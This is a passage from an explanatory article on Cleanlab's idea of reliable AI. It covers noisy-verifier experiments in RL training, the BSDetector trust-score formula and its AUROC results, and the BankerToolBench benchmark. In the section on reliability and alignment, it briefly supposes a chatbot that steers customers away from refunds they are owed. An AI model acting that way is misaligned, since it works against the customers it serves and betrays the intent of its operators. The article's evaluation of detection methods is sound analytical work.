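| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The loss was at most about one point up to 20% noise and about two points at 30%. The intervals include larger losses, and they reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. With half the results reversed, the average score fell to 0.355, below the model's score of 0.487 before training, though the runs varied widely.

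The model can learn from so many wrong results because the errors reverse all the results for a problem together. Suppose two answers to a problem are right and two are wrong. Correct results push the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Reversing all the results pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength, and it is still in the right direction. At 30% it is 0.4, and at 50% it is zero. The calculation is exact only when every answer contains code, and it ignores a rule in the training algorithm that limits large updates.

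Real verifiers are more likely to misjudge some of the answers to a problem than all of them, and these partial errors distort the comparison between answers. When the researchers reversed individual test results at random at a rate of 10%, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.854, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. The 0.854 figure comes from only two runs, but the difference suggests that an error rate alone is a poor measure of a verifier.

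The most realistic experiment replaced the Python tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a weaker 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when it was trained with correct results. The weaker verifier recognised more than 90% of correct code but also passed a lot of faulty code. It gave the model higher rewards during training than the stronger verifier did, so a developer who watched only the rewards would have chosen the worse verifier. The experiment used each verifier in only one training run, and the verifiers differed in several ways, so it can't show which kind of mistake lowered the score.

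Plesner and colleagues at first claimed more than this. They wrote that training tolerates up to 15% noise with "no significant performance loss", and advised developers to reduce false passes even if that meant more false fails. Their later analysis supports neither the claim nor the advice as a general rule. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Their experiment also could not separate the effects of the two kinds of mistake, because one kind failed every answer to a problem and the other passed every answer. Either way, all the answers got the same score, which left no difference for the model to learn from. The researchers also caution that their noise was random, while a real verifier may make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind.

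Other studies disagree about how much noise matters. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also found that language models tolerate substantial noise in their rewards. Rad and colleagues predict in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that a verifier's errors mainly slow learning, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If so, enough extra computing should make up for a poor verifier. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests that prediction on two smaller models and school mathematics problems. The models trained with a noisy verifier remained less accurate even when the researchers greatly increased the number of answers per problem.

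## What Cleanlab meant by reliable AI

Cleanlab's founders promised "reliable" AI from the start, but what they offered under that name changed. In 2022 they sold software that cleaned the data used to train models. In October 2023 they added a trust score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. By 2025 the company was promoting a layer of checks around a customer's AI system. In 2026 the founders returned to training data, this time for the most advanced models.

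Cleanlab's statements also set different standards for reliability. In a July 2023 press release on Business Wire, Northcutt said, "We don't guarantee perfection. We guarantee improvement." On its "About" page, Cleanlab says it aims to make generative AI "as reliable as traditional software". That is a much higher standard, because a payroll program that got one payslip in a hundred wrong would be unacceptable.

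### Wrong data as the cause of failure

Northcutt argues that AI is unreliable because it learns from bad data. In his 2022 history of the company, he compares a model trained on noisy labels to someone learning English from a teacher who gives the wrong word 10% of the time. In an October 2023 letter, he extends the argument to business AI in general, writing that while working at several large technology companies he repeatedly saw AI projects "choke" on ambiguous data, label errors, outliers and duplicates. In a Business Wire release from the same month, he calls mislabelled and poorly curated data "the core issue". The three founders also taught a course on data-centric AI at MIT.

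Their own experiments support part of this. Removing suspect labels greatly improved image models trained on very noisy labels. But correcting ImageNet's test labels barely changed the ranking of models, and moderate noise did little harm in Athalye's study of imperfect verifiers. Errors in a company's data may do more harm than random noise, because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. Still, even when a dataset contains many errors, a model may fail for other reasons.

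Northcutt doesn't say how many projects failed because of bad data. He cites an estimate that bad data cost American businesses about $3 trillion a year, but that estimate covers bad data in general, not failed AI.

Mueller's research also points to causes of wrong answers that cleaning data can't remove. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, Chen and Mueller (2023) attribute wrong answers to vague questions and to facts missing from the training data. Even training data without errors may lack the facts a user asks about. Chen and Mueller add that wrong answers sound as confident as right ones because developers have trained language models to write convincingly.

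### A score for every answer

Cleanlab responded to such cases by warning the user. Chen and Mueller's method, called BSDetector after "bad and speculative answers", became the basis of the company's Trustworthy Language Model. BSDetector only needs to send questions to a language model and read the replies, so in principle it works with any language model.

The model first answers the question with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The program then sends it the question five more times at a high temperature, with an instruction to reason step by step, and compares each new answer with the original. A small separate model estimates the probability that the two answers contradict each other. One minus that probability counts for 80% of the comparison score, and whether the answers are identical counts for the other 20%. The agreement is the average of the five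 scores.

Next, the program twice asks the model whether its original answer is correct, the second time adding "Are you really sure". "Correct" counts as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and the average is the self-judgement. Chen and Mueller used these fixed choices because models that rated their confidence out of 100 tended to give themselves more than 90. The two parts then form a weighted average:

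trust score = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-judgement

If four of the five new answers match the original and the fifth contradicts it, the agreement is 0.8. If the model replies "not sure" both times, its self-judgement is 0.5. The trust score is then 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71.

This doesn't mean the answer has a 71% chance of being correct. Chen and Mueller tested only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. Users therefore need some checked answers of their own to decide how low a score should trigger a warning.

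The table shows the AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first column of results is for a simpler measure of agreement that leaves out the step-by-step reasoning and the test for identical answers.

| Questions | Simple agreement | Self-judgement | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| Simpler maths (SVAMP) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
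| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector also came first on all four sets with an older OpenAI model. Part of its advantage came from comparing a quick answer with answers the model had reasoned through. Without the reasoning, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837, so the method may help less with models that always reason before they answer. On the common-sense questions, counting the words that two answers shared gave an AUROC of 0.857, better than the method's own comparison.

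The program can also use the score to choose among answers. When GPT-3.5 Turbo generated five answers and the program returned the one with the highest score, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%. On the common-sense questions, it rose by only half a point. Both gains took ten times as much computing.

### Tests by Cleanlab and by others

*Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), a post signed by all three founders, presented results for the commercial version. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, the trust score's AUROC ranged from 0.994 on GSM8K to 0.711 on diagnosing illnesses from patients' descriptions. On all five datasets, the trust score did better than both GPT-4's rating of its own answers and the probabilities it assigned to its words. But an AUROC of 0.711 means that when a wrong diagnosis is paired with a right one,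 the wrong one scores higher nearly three times out of ten. The founders' statement that the score "lets you identify when the LLM is hallucinating" is too strong for a task like that.

Cleanlab next tested its product against other detectors on systems that look up documents before answering. Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) used four datasets in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, and Sardana and Mueller (2025) used six in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*. Sardana and Mueller ranked the Trustworthy Language Model first on two of the six and in the top two on the rest. No detector did very well on one of the six, a set of simplified explanations of complicated subjects.

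Cleanlab chose the datasets for these comparisons and was selling one of the products compared. Sardana and Mueller left out several datasets because they found too many label errors in them. This fits the founders' work on test sets, but it also gave the company more control over the test. They also counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination. One rival, Vectara's HHEM, checks only whether an answer agrees with the retrieved documents, so the comparison partly measured it on a task it was not built for.

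Independent results are more mixed. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on models that answered without reasoning first. BSDetector ranked in the third tier overall across four small models. Deg, one of the two best methods, measures only how similar a model's sampled answers are and doesn't use the model's judgment of itself. The table gives the AUROC of BSDetector first and Deg second, and includes DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that the overall ranking didn't cover.

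| Model | Trivia | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.41 |

Deg did better in every comparison on the Llama models, while BSDetector did better or tied in seven of the nine others. Ou and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind depend on how well a model can assess its own answers, which would explain the difference. BSDetector can produce a score for any model, but the score is more useful for some models than for others. Where the AUROC is below 0.5, wrong answers scored higher than right ones more often than not. The margins of error reach about five points on the maths and programming questions.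 On average, the methods did much better on maths when the models reasoned first.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested the method's two halves, agreement and self-judgement, separately at the American health company CVS Health and found that agreement generally did better. On SVAMP, the best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.88 and the best measure of self-judgement had 0.51, which supports giving agreement the larger weight. But the best measure varied by dataset, so they recommend tuning the weights on checked answers from the intended use.

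Both independent studies tested published methods, not Cleanlab's product. According to its website, Cleanlab also used the probabilities of the words in an answer and "proprietary methods" that it did not describe there.

### A chatbot that is always wrong

In their 2024 post, the founders give the example of Air Canada, which had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Athalye and colleagues propose passing a question to a human whenever the trust score falls below a chosen threshold. This works best when the chatbot's answers vary, and it may miss a wrong policy that the chatbot gives every time.

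If all five new answers repeat the policy word for word, the agreement is 1. The published formula then gives a trust score of at least 0.7, even if the model twice rates its own answer incorrect, and a score of 1 if it twice rates the answer correct.

A real chatbot would probably word the policy differently each time and so lose the 20% for identical answers, which would make the agreement about 0.8. If the model was unsure of its answer, the trust score would be 0.71, the same as in the earlier example, where one answer in five contradicted the original. A correct policy, repeated just as consistently and judged the same way, would also score 0.71.

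Chen and Mueller foresaw that a model might repeat the same nonsense and included self-judgement partly to catch it. Self-judgement may work if the model is given the real policy and notices the conflict. But if the wrong policy comes from an outdated page in the airline's own files, the model will probably approve the answer, and so will a detector that compares the answer with those files. Somebody has to correct the page, which fits Northcutt's original argument about data.

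### Checks in a separate layer

The 2024 post described the trust score as a "layer of trust" around an existing model. Charles Meng, a Cleanlab author who was not a founder, developed the idea in *The Emerging Reliability Layer in the Modern AI Agent Stack* (2025), which divides an AI system into a core and a reliability layer. The core includes the model, its instructions and its sources of information. The reliability layer detects bad answers, alerts staff, enforces rules such as never discussing a certain topic, and lets experts correct the system. Meng advises companies to build the core themselves, because it sets their product apart, and to use a standard product for the reliability layer. Cleanlab sold such a product, which it called an "independent layer" that customers could add without changing their existing systems.

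With a separate layer, a company can replace its model without rebuilding the checks, and people who don't write code can change the rules. But Meng's only evidence that the division works is a few unnamed customers, and the layer isn't fully independent. The trust score comes from questioning a language model, often the one that wrote the answer, so the answer and the check can share a mistake. Sardana and Mueller raise this problem about simply asking a model to grade itself, and it partly applies to their own product. Meng also puts some checks in the core, such as tests that let an AI agent correct its own work.

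In his letter on the sale of Cleanlab, Northcutt told customers that reliability was still their biggest problem and "only getting worse". His remedy was again better data, this time for training frontier models. Such data may well improve a model's general knowledge and skills, but a chatbot can't learn from them what an airline's refund policy will be next month. The founders had also written in 2024 that language models would always hallucinate occasionally. If they were right, companies will still need checks, however good the training data.

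### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and alignment

The refund chatbot also shows how reliability differs from accuracy, robustness and alignment. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. To be reliable in Cleanlab's sense, it must also warn when an answer may be wrong. It is robust if it still answers correctly when a customer misspells a word or tries to trick it. It is aligned if it pursues the goals that people intend. A chatbot could state every policy correctly and flag its doubts but still be misaligned, for example if it steered customers away from refunds they are owed.

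Other researchers define reliability more broadly than Cleanlab did. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* divides it into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. The trust score mainly serves predictability, because it helps users anticipate which answers will be wrong. It uses consistency only as a clue that an answer is correct. Cleanlab's rules about forbidden topics cover part of safety, but the founders say little in their letters and posts about robustness or an AI system's goals.

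The founders were right that accuracy isn't enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that across 14 models released over 18 months, accuracy improved steadily but reliability improved only modestly.

Athalye's research on adversarial examples is directly relevant to robustness, but the company's main texts don't connect it with the trust score. In the 2024 post, Athalye and his co-authors don't mention this research, and they report results on ordinary questions, not on inputs designed to produce a high trust score for a wrong answer. In the 2022 history, Northcutt mentions Athalye's prize from a 2018 machine-learning conference, but only as a credential.

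### BankerToolBench

After the sale, the founders helped to measure whether AI agents could do a whole job to a professional standard. All three co-wrote *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for investment banking. The researchers consulted 502 current and former bankers, 172 of whom built the 100 tasks. In a typical task, an agent searches financial records, builds a spreadsheet that values a company, and prepares slides for a client. Each task took bankers five hours on average, and some took up to 21.

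Bankers wrote a checklist for each task. The checklists averaged 150 criteria, each weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). An agent's score is the weighted percentage of criteria that its work meets. Lau and colleagues tested nine models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest but failed nearly half of the criteria.

| Result for GPT-5.4 | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks in which it met every critical criterion | 2% |
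| Tasks with acceptable work on one attempt | 16% |
| Tasks with acceptable work on all three attempts | 13% |
| Work that bankers rated ready to send to a client | 0% |

"Acceptable" here means a score high enough that bankers would probably ask for light edits at most. Lau and colleagues consider success on all three attempts the better guide to reliability, because bankers don't have time to check every file in depth. This measure adds consistency to the founders' earlier idea of reliability, and it counts finished work instead of warnings about bad answers.

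The checklists may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The bankers wrote them after comparing their own work with an AI agent's attempt, which let them include whatever that agent had got wrong. However, reviewers checked that the criteria were not nitpicky or tailored to a single output.

Another AI agent did the grading. It agreed with bankers 88% of the time, while bankers agreed with each other 85% of the time. Lau and colleagues consider that accurate enough for training models because it exceeds the 85% minimum suggested by Athalye's study of imperfect verifiers. However, that study's later analysis did not support this minimum.

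The results date from April 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Handshake, which recruited the bankers through its own network, also has a commercial interest in the results. Lau and colleagues argue that models "could be easily trained" to do better at this work, and Handshake's data are meant for that kind of training. The researchers have published the tasks, checklists and grading program, so others can test newer models and check the grading.
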